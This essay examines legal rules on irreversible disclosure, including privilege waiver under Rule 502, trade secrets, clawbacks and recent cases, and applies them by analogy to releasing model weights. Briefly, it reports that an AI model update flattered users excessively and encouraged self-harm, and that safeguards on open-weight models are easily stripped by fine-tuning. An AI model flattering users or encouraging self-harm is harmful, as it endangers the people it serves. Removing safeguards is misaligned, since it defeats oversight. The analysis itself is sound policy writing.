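# Legal doctrines of irreversible disclosure and what they imply for releasing model weights

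## What is lost when information gets out

A disclosure is irreversible when other people hold copies of the information and the original holder cannot get them back. Courts have long dealt with such disclosures, as when lawyers send confidential papers to the other side by mistake, employees post their employers' secrets online, or newspapers print leaked memoranda. Judges and legislators have developed rules from these cases that determine when the holder keeps or loses a legal right in the information, and what a court will order people to do about copies already circulating.

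AI developers face a version of the same problem with model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on guarded servers and worry about theft. Courts have settled the law mostly for documents and industrial secrets, so anyone who applies it to weights is arguing by analogy.

### Weights and forms of access

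Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of very many simple units joined by connections, each with a number for its strength. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers against examples until the model's outputs are useful. The numbers are called weights, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight release, defines them as adjusting how a model "prioritises different aspects of its input data". The economics matter more for legal purposes. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. That spending produces a set of computer files that anyone who obtains them can copy for almost nothing.

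Most people who use AI never touch the weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests to the provider's computers through a programming interface (an API), and only the answers come back. Bengio and colleagues set out a scale of seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models that come with their training data and code. Condensed, and with gated access put in, it looks like this:

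| Form of access | What the user gets | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | An app or website that runs the model | Watch how people use the model, filter requests, change or withdraw the model, close accounts |
| API access | A channel for requests from the user's own software, sometimes with the option to fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) | The same |
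| Gated access | A copy of the weights, on terms, for approved recipients only | Hold known recipients to the terms |
| Open-weight release | A copy of the weights, for anyone who wants one | Stop its own distribution and publish newer versions |

In a staged release, the developer moves through these forms step by step, widening access each time and deciding again before each step. People often loosely call open-weight models "open source", although most such releases leave out the training code and data.

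The main distinction in the table is between access through an interface and having a copy. A provider that runs the model itself sees the requests, can put filters around the model, and can cut off a customer who misuses it. Someone with a copy runs it on their own machine, where the developer by default sees nothing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that any filters released with the model are trivial to switch off. Refusals trained into the model are harder to remove, but fine-tuning can remove them too, and users have already made thousands of text models with the safeguards disabled.

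### Why a published copy stays out

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI has also published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b. According to Casper and colleagues, it is downloaded over 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. If evaluators found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask Hugging Face to take the files down, but it could not replace the copies people had already downloaded.

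Bengio and colleagues regard removing model weights from the main hosting sites as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, who may not find another copy. Removal does little against a determined person, who can use a copy that somebody stored or re-hosted before the takedown. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that users can also pass weights directly to one another over peer-to-peer networks, even if the developer objects. They cite Meta's LLaMA 1, released in early 2023, as evidence that limits on who may use a model are hard to enforce once the weights are out.

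Releasing weights also makes a model's flaws harder to correct. A provider that hosts a model can change it for every user at once, whereas a fix to an open-weight model works only if the people running copies choose to install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about businesses that build products on open models. Those businesses have reasons to want the fix, but a person who uses the old version because of its flaw has a reason to keep it.

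Developers who favour openness also accept that release is irreversible. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework jointly for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models, call release "one-directional" because a closed model can become open later, but never the reverse. Thinking Machines likewise treats release as irreversible in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published a few weeks after the company released two open-weight models. People disagree about how much the irreversibility matters. That depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already possible without it, and in 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found the existing research insufficient to measure it for most kinds of misuse.

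Running or fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of hardware and skill, which also limits misuse. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of frontier open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But the developer can't control this limit, and it weakens as hardware gets cheaper, while the released copies remain available.

Permanence is a large part of what users of open weights want. Companies regularly retire their closed models, and scientists can then no longer repeat experiments done on them. A laboratory with a model on its own disk can keep using it, but that access would be less secure if the developer could recall the weights. Running a model locally also lets a hospital or bank avoid sending its patients' or customers' data to anyone, and this privacy would be weaker if the developer could monitor every copy.

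Weights can also get out against the developer's will. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they doubted current security would hold against the most capable attackers. A thief would have a model that its developer had never prepared for release, and would face none of the legal and commercial pressures that keep a company careful.

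### Secrecy, protection and control

"Losing" information can mean at least three things, and people who say a leaked secret is gone for good tend not to distinguish between them.

Three things can be lost when information gets out. The first is secrecy in fact, meaning that outsiders do not have the information. The second is legal protection, a right in the information that a court will recognise. The third is control over use, the practical power to decide who does what with the information. Control can come from technology, as when a provider runs the model on its own servers, or from law, as when people obey a court order or fear a lawsuit.

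Patents show that the three need not go together. An inventor who wants a patent must publish a description full enough for a skilled person to make the invention. The inventor deliberately gives up secrecy in exchange for a right to exclude everyone else for a fixed term, even someone who later has the same idea independently. Cases are harder when the holder meant to keep the information to itself, and the law of privilege is a good example.

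Privilege is the right to keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of legal proceedings. Here the term also covers the related protection for papers that lawyers prepare for litigation, which American lawyers call work product. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court said the purpose of privilege is "to encourage full and frank communication between attorneys and their clients". A drug company's lawyers had sent managers abroad a questionnaire about suspicious payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The Court refused to make the company hand them over, reasoning that lawyers cannot give sound advice unless employees tell them what happened. Because privilege protects secrecy for the sake of the relationship between lawyer and client, the right may continue after the secret gets out.

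### A privileged document in the newspapers

It did so in *Smith v. Armour Pharmaceutical Co.* (1993), a case before the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. The plaintiff, who had haemophilia, alleged that he had contracted HIV from the defendants' blood-clotting products. Years earlier, Ed Cutter, an in-house lawyer at Cutter Laboratories, had written a memorandum to several of its managers. He wrote that little was known about AIDS or any link to the company's products, but that "litigation is inevitable", and he recommended steps that would show the company had been diligent in passing on what it knew to doctors.

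The memorandum became public in two stages. In an earlier lawsuit, outside lawyers for Miles, Cutter's parent company, mistakenly included it in documents for the other side. Miles acted as soon as it found out. Both sides agreed that nobody would use or distribute the memorandum, and the court confirmed the agreement in an order. But the plaintiffs' attorney was also working on a similar case, and he or his office gave the memorandum to an expert witness and to the press. Newspapers from Alaska to Florida reported what was in it.

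The plaintiff in *Smith* wanted to rely on the memorandum and argued that it had become public knowledge. Judge James Lawrence King agreed that in practical terms "the document has lost any semblance of confidentiality", but held that it was still privileged. Under Florida law, as he read it, the privilege belongs to the client, and only the client can give it up, and only intentionally. An older doctrine, associated with the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, ended the privilege once the contents became public by any route. King thought Florida's legislature had rejected that doctrine. He also argued that the newer rule was better, because under the older one anyone who stole a privileged document could destroy the privilege by getting the document into the newspapers.

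King granted a narrow remedy, striking every reference to the memorandum from the case and barring the plaintiff from citing it there again. He did not order the newspapers to do anything or require anyone to return a copy. Two federal appeals courts had already refused to let trial judges use protective orders to control documents that the parties had obtained outside the case. King distinguished those decisions, reasoning that a judge has much wider power over what happens in the courtroom than over what people do outside it.

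The decision is weak precedent because it comes from a single trial judge applying Florida law, and most other courts that looked at the same memorandum allowed its use. One held that the newspaper coverage had ended any claim to confidentiality. Another found that the company had given up the privilege by discussing the document with reporters, and a third blamed poor supervision of the document production. Since 2008, Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has governed mistaken disclosures in federal proceedings, even where the underlying claim arises under state law. Under that rule, the outcome depends on whether the holder took reasonable steps before and after the mistake, not only on what the holder intended.

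Still, those courts disagreed about the same document and the same loss of secrecy. Of the three stated reasons for ending the privilege, two concern the company's own conduct and only one rests on publicity itself. So even for the judges who ruled against Miles, whether a document is still secret is a separate question from whether the law still protects it.

### Trade secrets and injunctions

Trade secret law ties protection to secrecy much more tightly. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1839, a trade secret is business or technical information that has economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction separately requires that the information be "actually secret". In *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), the Supreme Court said the purposes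 of trade secret law are to maintain standards of commercial ethics and to encourage invention. Harshaw, a division of Kewanee, had spent more than $1 million and some seventeen years learning to grow a 17-inch crystal for detecting radiation. Former employees joined a new competitor, Bicron, which grew one within about eight months of its founding. The law gave Harshaw a claim because the employees had broken a confidence, but it would have given none against a rival who worked out the process independently or by studying the finished crystal. Protection also ends if the information becomes generally known, even when the owner did nothing wrong.

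Rowe (2007) compared trade secret law with privilege law in *Saving Trade Secret Disclosures on the Internet Through Sequential Preservation*. She imagined a disgruntled employee who posts the source code of an unreleased operating system on a website. The company has it removed soon after discovering it, but a stranger has already downloaded the code. When he notices the next day that it is gone from the site, he offers his copy for sale at $50. The court refuses to stop him because the code is no longer secret. Rowe thought this unjust in extreme cases and looked to the privilege decisions, including *Smith*, for a way to soften the rule. She conceded that trade secret law has no direct parallel, because its protection ends once the information is no longer secret.

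The company in her example asked for an injunction, a court order requiring someone to do something or stop doing it. An injunction is meant to prevent harm rather than compensate for it afterward, as damages do. Its main use is against irreparable harm, the kind that no later payment can adequately repair. A preliminary injunction keeps things as they are until trial, so that the judgment isn't pointless when it comes. The trial court in *Kewanee* issued a permanent injunction that barred the former employees from using or disclosing 20 of the 40 claimed secrets until the information became public or they obtained it from someone entitled to give it.

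An injunction restores some control over use, but only over people whom the court can identify and reach. Rowe quotes a judge who complained in 1995 that an anonymous defendant, or one with no money, can destroy a valuable secret on the internet and leave nobody to hold liable. A court may also refuse to restrain a known defendant. In 1999 Ford asked a federal court to stop a website operator from publishing its confidential documents. The judge accepted that Ford could show the operator had misappropriated its trade secrets, but refused the order on free-speech grounds.

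### Documents and weights

The Cutter memorandum could not be made secret again, but it kept its legal protection, at least before Judge King. Miles regained control of it only in the courtroom, which mattered a great deal because a jury was about to decide whether the company should pay. The damage to the company's reputation remained.

A judge can refuse to consider a leaked privileged document, but refusing to consider a set of weights would not prevent the uses that worry people, which take place on private computers, possibly in another country. The analogy to privilege looks weak here. In another respect, weights are the easier case. Someone who reads a memorandum and gives it back still knows what it said, but nobody can memorise billions of numbers, so a person who deletes every copy of a model can no longer run it. If everyone holding a leaked model obeyed an order to delete it,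 the weights would be secret again. That may be realistic when one departing employee has the only stray copy, but not after the model has spent a month on a public download site.

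## When a mistaken disclosure forfeits privilege

Judge King let Miles keep its privilege in the Cutter memorandum because the company had never meant to give it up. In federal proceedings today, lack of intent would not be enough under Rule 502. A holder who discloses privileged papers by mistake can lose the privilege if it was careless beforehand, even if it acts quickly once it discovers the mistake.

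Mistaken disclosures usually happen in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when the parties must hand each other relevant documents. Each side withholds its privileged documents and "produces" the rest. When a side has tens of thousands of emails to sort, it produces some privileged ones by mistake.

### The law before 2008

Federal courts used to disagree about when a mistaken disclosure forfeits privilege. *Failing to Keep the Cat in the Bag* (Sunshine, 2020) describes three approaches and the reasons judges gave for them.

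Some courts followed Wigmore and treated any disclosure as a waiver. A federal court in Maine reasoned in 1992 that nobody can undo outsiders' knowledge of a communication: "One cannot 'unring' a bell." Other judges stressed fault. In 1988 a Massachusetts court endorsed the view that "inadvertence" is a polite word for negligence, and that people normally bear the consequences of their negligence. These judges reasoned that the leak itself proved the holder's precautions inadequate, so there was no point in examining them. Under the strict rule, courts also didn't have to determine what anyone had intended.

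A federal court in Illinois took the opposite position in *Mendenhall* (1982). The judge reasoned that a waiver is the intentional surrender of a known right, so nobody can waive a right by accident. The privilege also belongs to the client, so a lawyer's mistake cannot give it away. The lawyer had overlooked privileged papers in a set of only 28 documents, and the judge thought this might well have been negligent but found no waiver. Another judge who disliked the strict rule pointed out that under it a client could lose the privilege because of a stolen car, a lost briefcase or a misdirected fax. The weakness of the no-waiver approach is that it depends on the holder's intent, and Wigmore had already observed that no self-interested party would admit to intending a waiver.

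Most courts ended up in between, weighing the circumstances of each mistake. They often used a list of factors from *Lois Sportswear v. Levi Strauss* (1985), a decision of the federal trial court in Manhattan. The explanatory note to Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence gives five:

- how reasonable the holder's precautions were
- how long the holder took to rectify the error
- the scope of discovery
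- the extent of the disclosure
- the "overriding issue of fairness"

No single factor decided the outcome. Courts considered the extent of the disclosure relative to the scope of discovery, since mistakenly producing ten letters is more forgivable among a million documents than among fifty. Some judges merge these two factors and count four in total.

The balancing test was sensible but hard to predict, and a wrong guess could have serious consequences. In 1989 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that a mistaken disclosure automatically waived privilege over everything on the same subject, including documents the holder had never disclosed. Companies responded by paying lawyers to check every document. Verizon's representatives told the committee drafting a new rule that the company had spent $13.5 million on a single privilege review, according to Crowell & Moring's *Congress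 Passes New Federal Rule of Evidence to Address Privilege Issues*.

### The three elements of Rule 502(b)

Congress enacted Rule 502 in September 2008. Subdivision (b) covers disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency. Such a disclosure does not waive privilege if the holder proves that it was inadvertent, that they took reasonable steps to prevent it, and that they promptly took reasonable steps to rectify the error.

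The drafters called this a "middle ground". Under their rule, a holder who fails the test loses privilege only over the documents it disclosed, because a mistaken disclosure no longer waives privilege over related papers. The holder does not have to search what it has sent for mistakes, but it must follow up on any obvious sign that it sent something privileged by accident.

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(5)(B) sets the procedure for a clawback, which is a demand that the recipient give up material sent by mistake. The sender notifies the recipient of its privilege claim and the basis for it. The recipient must then promptly return, sequester (set aside) or destroy the documents and any copies, and may not use or disclose them until the claim is resolved. If the recipient has already passed them on, it must take reasonable steps to get them back. It may also give the documents to the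 judge under seal and ask for a ruling. The procedure doesn't determine whether the privilege survives, so a sender can follow it and still lose under Rule 502(b).

The drafters of Rule 502(b) said they had not codified the *Lois Sportswear* factors but had left the rule flexible enough to accommodate them. Judges still use the factors, but in a different way. If a judge weighed all the factors together, excellent precautions could make up for a slow reaction. Rule 502(b) instead requires the holder to satisfy each of three elements, so strength on one cannot make up for failure on another. This makes the rule stricter for a holder who is weak on a single element, but it gives more certainty to one who satisfies all three, since the judge has no separate fairness factor to weigh against the holder.

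Fairness can still affect how a judge applies an element of the rule, but it cannot preserve privilege for a holder who fails one. McGuireWoods (2008), a law firm, quotes a statement in the Congressional Record that the rule "is not intended to foreclose notions of fairness". Its example is a recipient who has already relied on the documents, in which case a judge may look harder at whether the holder reacted promptly enough.

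The meaning of "inadvertent" is also disputed. In April 2025 Judge John Chun, of the federal trial court in Seattle, refused to let Amazon claw back privileged documents from a production of almost 14 million, which some 160 reviewers had helped to prepare. He held that a reviewer's error in coding a privileged document as non-privileged did not make the production inadvertent, as Gibson Dunn's *New District Court Ruling Would Effectively Eliminate Clawbacks of Privileged Documents* (2025) explains. Some of the old no-waiver courts had similarly distinguished an accident from a conscious decision that turned out to be wrong. If other judges adopt Chun's reading, the rule will protect very little, because miscoding is one of the most common ways for privileged documents to be produced by mistake. The order was under challenge in a higher court by June 2025, according to King & Spalding's *Washington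 District Court Limits Litigants’ Ability to Claw Back Privileged Documents* (2025).

### Arena's 5,400 documents

Judge Subramanian's August 10, 2026 ruling in *United States of America v. Max McDermott* is the fullest recent treatment of reasonable steps. Arena, an investment firm, lent McDermott $10 million in 2022 to expand two real estate companies. It came to believe that he had diverted the money, sued him in state court and reported him to federal prosecutors. The prosecutors asked for relevant documents, and in December 2024 Arena voluntarily gave them 22,279, of which about 5,400 (24%) were privileged.

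Arena had told its outside lawyers to withhold privileged material and had given them a list of search terms for finding it. The lawyers worried that the list might also flag emails between Arena and McDermott, which couldn't be privileged because McDermott was the opponent. They therefore told the firm running the search to mark a document as non-privileged if it contained both a term from the list and one of seven other terms, such as "McDermott" or the names of his lawyers.

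This released the emails the lawyers had in mind, but it also released emails in which Arena and its own lawyers discussed McDermott. Arena had thousands of those after suing him for two years. Roughly 1,900 of the released documents were communications with the same outside lawyers who ran the review. Searching for the names only in the address fields would have distinguished emails to McDermott from emails about him.

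McDermott's expert, Maura Grossman, pointed out that the instruction inverted the usual method. Lawyers normally use search terms to pick out documents to withhold. If the terms are too broad, they withhold some harmless documents, which they can release later. Arena's lawyers used terms to pick out documents to release, so an overly broad search disclosed privileged documents.

Nobody at Arena noticed the disclosure for fourteen months. Prosecutors indicted McDermott in September 2025 and gave him the documents, as the rules of criminal procedure required. He wanted to use eleven of them in other litigation, and the prosecutors told Arena on February 9, 2026. Arena sent a clawback letter within 24 hours and identified all 5,400 documents within three weeks, but Subramanian ruled that it had waived the privilege.

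### What a sample of 50 can show

Subramanian faulted the quality control as well as the search instruction. One of Arena's lawyers had asked for a sample of 50 documents marked non-privileged, as a quick check. The lawyer did not state in any declaration that anyone had read the sample.

If 24% of a large set of documents is privileged, a random sample of 50 would contain twelve privileged documents on average, and the probability that it would contain none is 0.76⁵⁰, or about one in a million. Even a reviewer who recognised just half of the privileged documents would miss them all in only about one sample in 600. Subramanian concluded that the lawyer either lacked proper training or supervision, or never did the check, or both.

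With lower error rates the picture changes:

| Share of documents that are privileged | Chance that a random sample of 50 has none | Average number in a sample of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | About 1 in a million | 576 |
| 5% | 8% | 120 |
| 2% | 36% | 48 |
| 1% | 61% | 24 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2.4 |

Grossman thought 2,400 documents a reasonable sample for a production like this one. The judge didn't need to decide whether 50 was too few, because an honest review of 50 would have exposed Arena's actual mistake. But a clean result from a sample that small would not have shown much. It would have missed a 1% error rate about 60% of the time. Even if 6% of the set, about 1,300 documents, had been privileged, a sample of 50 would have included none of them roughly one time in twenty.

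Arena argued that errors are practically unavoidable in large productions. Judge Subramanian accepted this in general, but used the old factors of scope and extent to test whether it held here. Grossman described 22,000 documents as a small production by current standards, and said that with proper sampling the share of privileged documents that slip through is typically well below 1%. Arena calculated its error rate as a share of all the documents its lawyers had collected, which lowered the rate to 2.42%. The judge held that the rate should be based on the documents actually produced. He cited earlier cases in which judges had found waiver at around 5%, and even at 200 documents out of 70,000, but stressed that the ratio is only a sign of carelessness and does not by itself decide whether privilege is waived.

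### Reasonable in the aggregate

Arena had taken several precautions. It hired lawyers and told them to withhold privileged material, supplied the search terms, and had the lawyers and an outside vendor run the searches. A cover letter also stated that any mistaken disclosure would not waive privilege. Subramanian was willing to call each step reasonable, although he doubted that a boilerplate sentence in a letter could prevent anything.

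He held that "reasonable steps" must be "reasonable in the aggregate", meaning that they must add up to a sensible effort to prevent the disclosure that happened, and that "some reasonable steps" are not enough. Otherwise a holder could avoid waiver in almost any case by showing that it had hired a lawyer and a search firm. He compared Arena to a skydiver who checks the weather, the fuel and the harness, but takes a pack from a corner where used ones are lying around without checking that it contains a parachute.

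A court could easily apply this test with hindsight, since after any leak it can identify a check that would have caught the mistake. Subramanian guarded against this by relying on an earlier decision, under which courts judge precautions by the risks the holder could foresee when it took them. Arena's lawyers could readily have foreseen that their own emails would mention the man they were suing.

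The judge was also harder on Arena because it had no deadline. The drafters of Rule 502 listed time constraints among the things a judge may consider, and a party rushing to meet a court's timetable can expect some allowance for mistakes. But Arena did not have to give the prosecutors anything. When it said it had felt time pressure, the judge replied that it could have asked for more time.

### Folder names and an unopened file

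In two other recent cases, a simple check would have exposed the mistake. One was *Wilson Aerospace v. Boeing*, which Judge Chun decided in February 2026. Wilson had sued Boeing for taking its intellectual property, then sent Boeing 31,393 documents from a hard drive, about 2% of them privileged. On the day it produced the documents, Wilson told Boeing it was concerned that one batch was probably privileged. Within five days, Boeing found 181 documents that looked privileged, most of them in folders called "Lawsuit" and "Lawsuit Research". Wilson later tried to claw back 576 documents. Berman's *Privilege Waived Because Pre-Production Measures Were Not Shown to Be Reasonable* quotes the ruling at length.

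With 2% of the documents privileged, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them more than a third of the time, so a small spot check might have missed the problem. But the folders were labelled, and searching for "attorney client" or "privilege" would have caught at least 82 of the documents. Chun thought it irresponsible to send out papers with a privilege warning on the first page.

Wilson also failed to prove what precautions it had taken. It mentioned filters for lawyers' names and email addresses but refused to disclose the search terms, arguing at one point that they were privileged. Its lawyer's declaration described a manual review that had excluded 1,500 documents. Sidley's *Notable Cases and Events in eDiscovery* (2026) reports that the declaration referred only to trade secrets and proprietary drawings and did not describe any step to catch privileged documents. A privilege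 holder that took good precautions but kept poor records of them could lose privilege for the same reason.

In *Straub v. Persolve, LLC*, Hume (2025), a magistrate in Delaware's Court of Chancery, applied a state rule with the same three elements. Straub was seeking access to a company's records, and his lawyer meant to send the company 71 emails. A software bug at the search firm copied the entire review set of more than 700 emails into the production folder, and the lawyer had the resulting file sent without opening it.

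Hume accepted that the disclosure was inadvertent and found that Straub's side acted with appropriate haste, sending a clawback letter the day it learned of the mistake. Straub still lost the privilege, because checking the file would have taken minutes and shown far more emails than the lawyer had selected. Hume contrasted this with two earlier Delaware cases in which the holder kept its privilege. In one, outside lawyers had reviewed every document and the mistakes made up less than 0.1% of the total. The other involved 20 documents in a production of more than 140,000 pages.

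*Straub* is better evidence than *McDermott* that acting quickly after a disclosure does not make up for carelessness before it. In *McDermott*, Subramanian found that Arena had not done enough to prevent the disclosure, and never decided whether its response was adequate. In *Straub*, Hume found that Straub's response was adequate but that he had still waived privilege. *Straub* is imperfect evidence, though, because Hume also counted something besides carelessness against him when weighing fairness: the mistakenly disclosed emails revealed that Straub had kept a store of company emails that his lawyer had implied he couldn't access. Hume limited the waiver to that case and declined to decide what other courts should do with the emails.

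Privilege holders do sometimes win. *Ligado Can Claw Back Emails In Ch. 11 Discovery With Boeing* (Geoghegan, 2026) reported that in March 2026 a Delaware bankruptcy judge allowed Ligado, a telecommunications group, to demand the return of emails it had accidentally given to Boeing. *McDermott*, *Wilson* and *Straub* are all trial-court decisions, so other courts are free to disagree with them. Appeals courts have given little guidance. Sunshine concluded after ten years that the rule had improved parts of the law but fallen well short of its framers' hopes.

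### Clients who pay for their lawyers' mistakes

Arena hired professionals, told them what to protect and gave them the means to find it. The lawyers wrote the bad instruction and skipped the check, yet Arena lost the privilege in 5,400 documents. The *Mendenhall* approach was meant to prevent this injustice, and in 2007 a federal judge in Oklahoma wrote that finding a waiver when the client knows nothing of the mistake only punishes the innocent. The wording of Rule 502(b) gives this objection some support, since the "holder" must take reasonable steps, and the holder is the client.

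Subramanian answered in a footnote that Arena could not escape waiver by giving the work to others who then made the mistakes. He cited *Bank Brussels Lambert v. Credit Lyonnais* (1995), in which the judge conceded that the privilege belongs to the client but observed that a lawyer's negligence can forfeit many of a client's rights. That judge thought looking at the lawyers' precautions was the best way to reconcile the purpose of privilege with the realities of producing documents.

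This answer is more practical than moral, and it doesn't show that Arena deserved to lose anything. But lawyers and search firms do nearly all of this work, so if courts ignored their mistakes, the requirement of care would apply to almost nobody. Clients are also better placed than their opponents to choose the lawyers and insist on a proper check. The argument is weaker for a client who could not have judged the lawyers' methods, and the rulings give that client little protection.

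### Care in keeping weights

No court has applied Rule 502(b) to model weights, and none could directly, because the rule covers only privileged material. Trade secret law has its own requirement of reasonable measures. But judges in privilege cases have had to work out in detail how to protect information whose disclosure can't be undone, and parts of their reasoning would apply to a developer protecting model weights.

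Judges measure care by foreseeable risk, so a developer need not have anticipated everything. A former employee whose password still works is an obvious danger, as is a storage folder open to anyone with the link. Theft by a very capable attacker is also foreseeable, but a developer might fail to stop it without having been careless, because reasonable steps don't have to succeed. The developer's position would be much worse if it had left a full copy of the weights with a contractor whose security it never checked. On the reasoning in *McDermott*, heavy spending on guarding its main servers would not make up for that.

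The point about deadlines applies to mistakes made during a voluntary release. A developer might upload the weights of a larger model than the one it meant to publish, or send approved recipients the wrong version. It would probably defend the mistake by saying that competitors were about to release something similar. That defense is closer to Arena's complaint of time pressure than to a court deadline, because the developer chose the date and could have moved it. The argument does not extend to a deliberate open-weight release, because there the developer sends what it intended to send.

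Acting quickly after a leak would help a model developer even less than it helped Straub. His clawback letter went to a known opponent under a court's supervision, whereas people who download weights from a public site may be anonymous and may have no duty to the developer. The developer should still act fast, because people may make more copies every hour, but it has to take nearly all useful precautions before the leak.

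The error rates in these cases apply less well to model weights. A party has done well if it discloses only one privileged letter among 100,000 documents, but a single complete copy of a model's weights exposes all of them. Random sampling is a poor way to guard against one misplaced file. The check Hume wanted in *Straub* fits better. Before sending anything, someone opens the folder and compares its contents with what should be there.

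## Protection arranged before disclosure

The disclaimer in Arena's cover letter did not save its privilege, because a holder's own statement does not determine how a court will treat a disclosure. The holder has to arrange reliable protection before disclosing the documents. It can ask a judge for an order, get a promise from the recipients, or let them examine the information without giving them a copy.

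### The non-waiver order

Under Rule 502(d), a federal judge may order that disclosures connected with a pending case do not waive privilege, either in that case or in any other federal or state proceeding. The privilege holder need not show that it was careful unless the order makes care a condition.

Under Rule 502(e), the parties to a case can agree not to treat a disclosure as a waiver, but the agreement binds only them unless a judge puts it into an order. Suppose a company mistakenly gives a privileged letter to a customer who is suing it. If the two sides have only a private agreement, the customer must give the letter back, but a second customer suing in another state can still argue that the company waived its privilege. A non-waiver order in the first case defeats that argument.

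Courts normally decide the rights of the people in front of them, so an order that affects outsiders needs some justification. The explanatory note in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023) justifies such orders on the basis of cost. An order confined to a single case would do little to make privilege review cheaper, because companies would still fear that one mistake could hurt them in other lawsuits. Outsiders also lose very little. They had no right to see the privileged letter before the company's mistake, and the order only stops them from benefiting from it. The order settles how other judges must treat the disclosure without commanding outsiders to do anything.

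Only a change in the law of privilege could provide this protection, because the clawback procedure in the civil rules doesn't settle whether disclosure waives privilege. While that procedure was still a proposal, Judge Paul Grimm, of the federal trial court in Maryland, thought "no prudent party" would rely on it without a ruling on waiver. Congress dealt with the problem by enacting Rule 502 as a statute that also applies in state courts.

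With an order in place, the parties can safely do less privilege review. The explanatory note mentions "quick peek" arrangements, in which one side lets the other look through its documents before reviewing them for privilege. The other side chooses the documents it wants, and the holder then reviews only those.

### Amazon's two orders

The wording of an order can decide whether a party gets back documents it has released, as Amazon found in two sets of antitrust cases before Judge Chun in Seattle. In both, Amazon reviewed documents for privilege a second time, released some it had previously withheld, and then tried to claw them back. Judge Chun refused in April 2025 in *De Coster*, the consumer litigation. Five months later, in a suit by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), he allowed most of what Amazon asked for.

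The consumers and Amazon first agreed on a broad clause under which producing a document would not waive privilege. In July 2024 Judge Chun approved a later order, also agreed by the parties, that expressly invoked the protections of Rule 502(b). He explained in *De Coster v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (W.D. Wash. 2025) that the later order was more specific and governed any document Amazon had reviewed before producing it. Amazon therefore had to show that its disclosures were inadvertent, which was hard because it had told the court that more than 200 lawyers took part in the second review.

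The order in the FTC case left much less to interpretation. According to the law firm Fredrikson, it said that production "whether inadvertent or otherwise" would not waive privilege and that the provisions of Rule 502(b) "do not apply". eDiscovery Today's *Two out of Three Clawback Requests Granted for Amazon* (2025) reports that Chun held this gave Amazon a "free hand in clawing back documents". The FTC suspected that Amazon wanted the documents back because it disliked the testimony about them. Chun did not think that mattered, since the FTC did not contend that Amazon had used the documents itself, for example by citing them in a filing. He also let Amazon take back two documents that had come up in depositions (sworn interviews before trial), although its lawyers had waited up to three and a half hours to object formally.

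Amazon could not claw back the documents it had given the FTC during the investigation before the lawsuit. The parties had agreed, for convenience, to treat these documents as "deemed produced in this litigation," but Judge Chun would not infer from that phrase that they meant a later non-waiver order to apply retroactively. Rule 502(b) therefore governed. It protects only inadvertent disclosures, and Amazon had never claimed that it handed the documents over by accident. Chun refused to reconsider in December 2025 (Koenig, 2025, *Amazon Still Can't Claw Back FTC Probe Documents*).

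These rulings are about as close to a controlled comparison as case law gets, because they involve the same judge, the same company and much the same kind of mistake. Chun drew the comparison himself when Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn his April ruling. His short answer to the appeals court, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *De Coster v. Amazon.com Inc* (2025), pointed out that Amazon had proposed wording for a non-waiver order in the FTC case and then, less than six months later, agreed to different wording with the consumers. The Ninth Circuit declined to step in. Its order, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *In re Amazon.com, Inc*, rested on the high bar for that kind of emergency review, so it gives other judges little guidance on whether Chun was right. Amazon did not lose every such dispute with consumers. Adlin (2025), in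 *Judge OKs Amazon's Evidence Clawback In Antitrust Suits*, reported in October 2025 that a Seattle judge had let the company take back certain documents over the consumers' objections.

### An agreement in three bullet points

When Irth Solutions sued Windstream, a communications company, over a contract, the two sides had less protection than either of Amazon's orders offered. In July 2016 their lawyers decided by telephone that the case was too small to need a non-waiver order, and they recorded their own terms in an email. Under those terms, a party that inadvertently produced a privileged document would notify the other side, which would destroy or return it, and the production would not waive privilege.

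The following January, Windstream's lawyers produced 43 privileged documents, more than a tenth of the readable pages they sent. Magistrate Judge Jolson of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio described what went wrong in *irth Solutions, LLC v. Windstream Communications LLC* (2017). The lawyer who checked for privilege did not know the name of Windstream's in-house counsel, even though three of the documents carried her signature block and title. Ten more contained a request for "guidance from legal". Windstream's lawyers noticed the mistake after twelve days and asked for the documents back. Irth's lawyers set them aside but would not return them, because they doubted that a large firm could have produced them by accident.

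In March, while the two sides were still arguing about this, Windstream's lawyers sent Irth the same 43 documents again. Irth had asked for a searchable version of the production. A lawyer prepared a folder without the privileged documents, but support staff converted the original folder instead, and she did not catch the error in her spot check.

Jolson found that judges read such agreements in three ways. Some enforce even a cursory agreement, however careless the privilege holder was. Others enforce it unless the holder was completely reckless. The strictest apply Rule 502(b) unless the agreement gives concrete directions on each of the rule's elements, including the precautions the parties must take. She rejected the most lenient reading and held that Windstream had waived its privilege under the other two.

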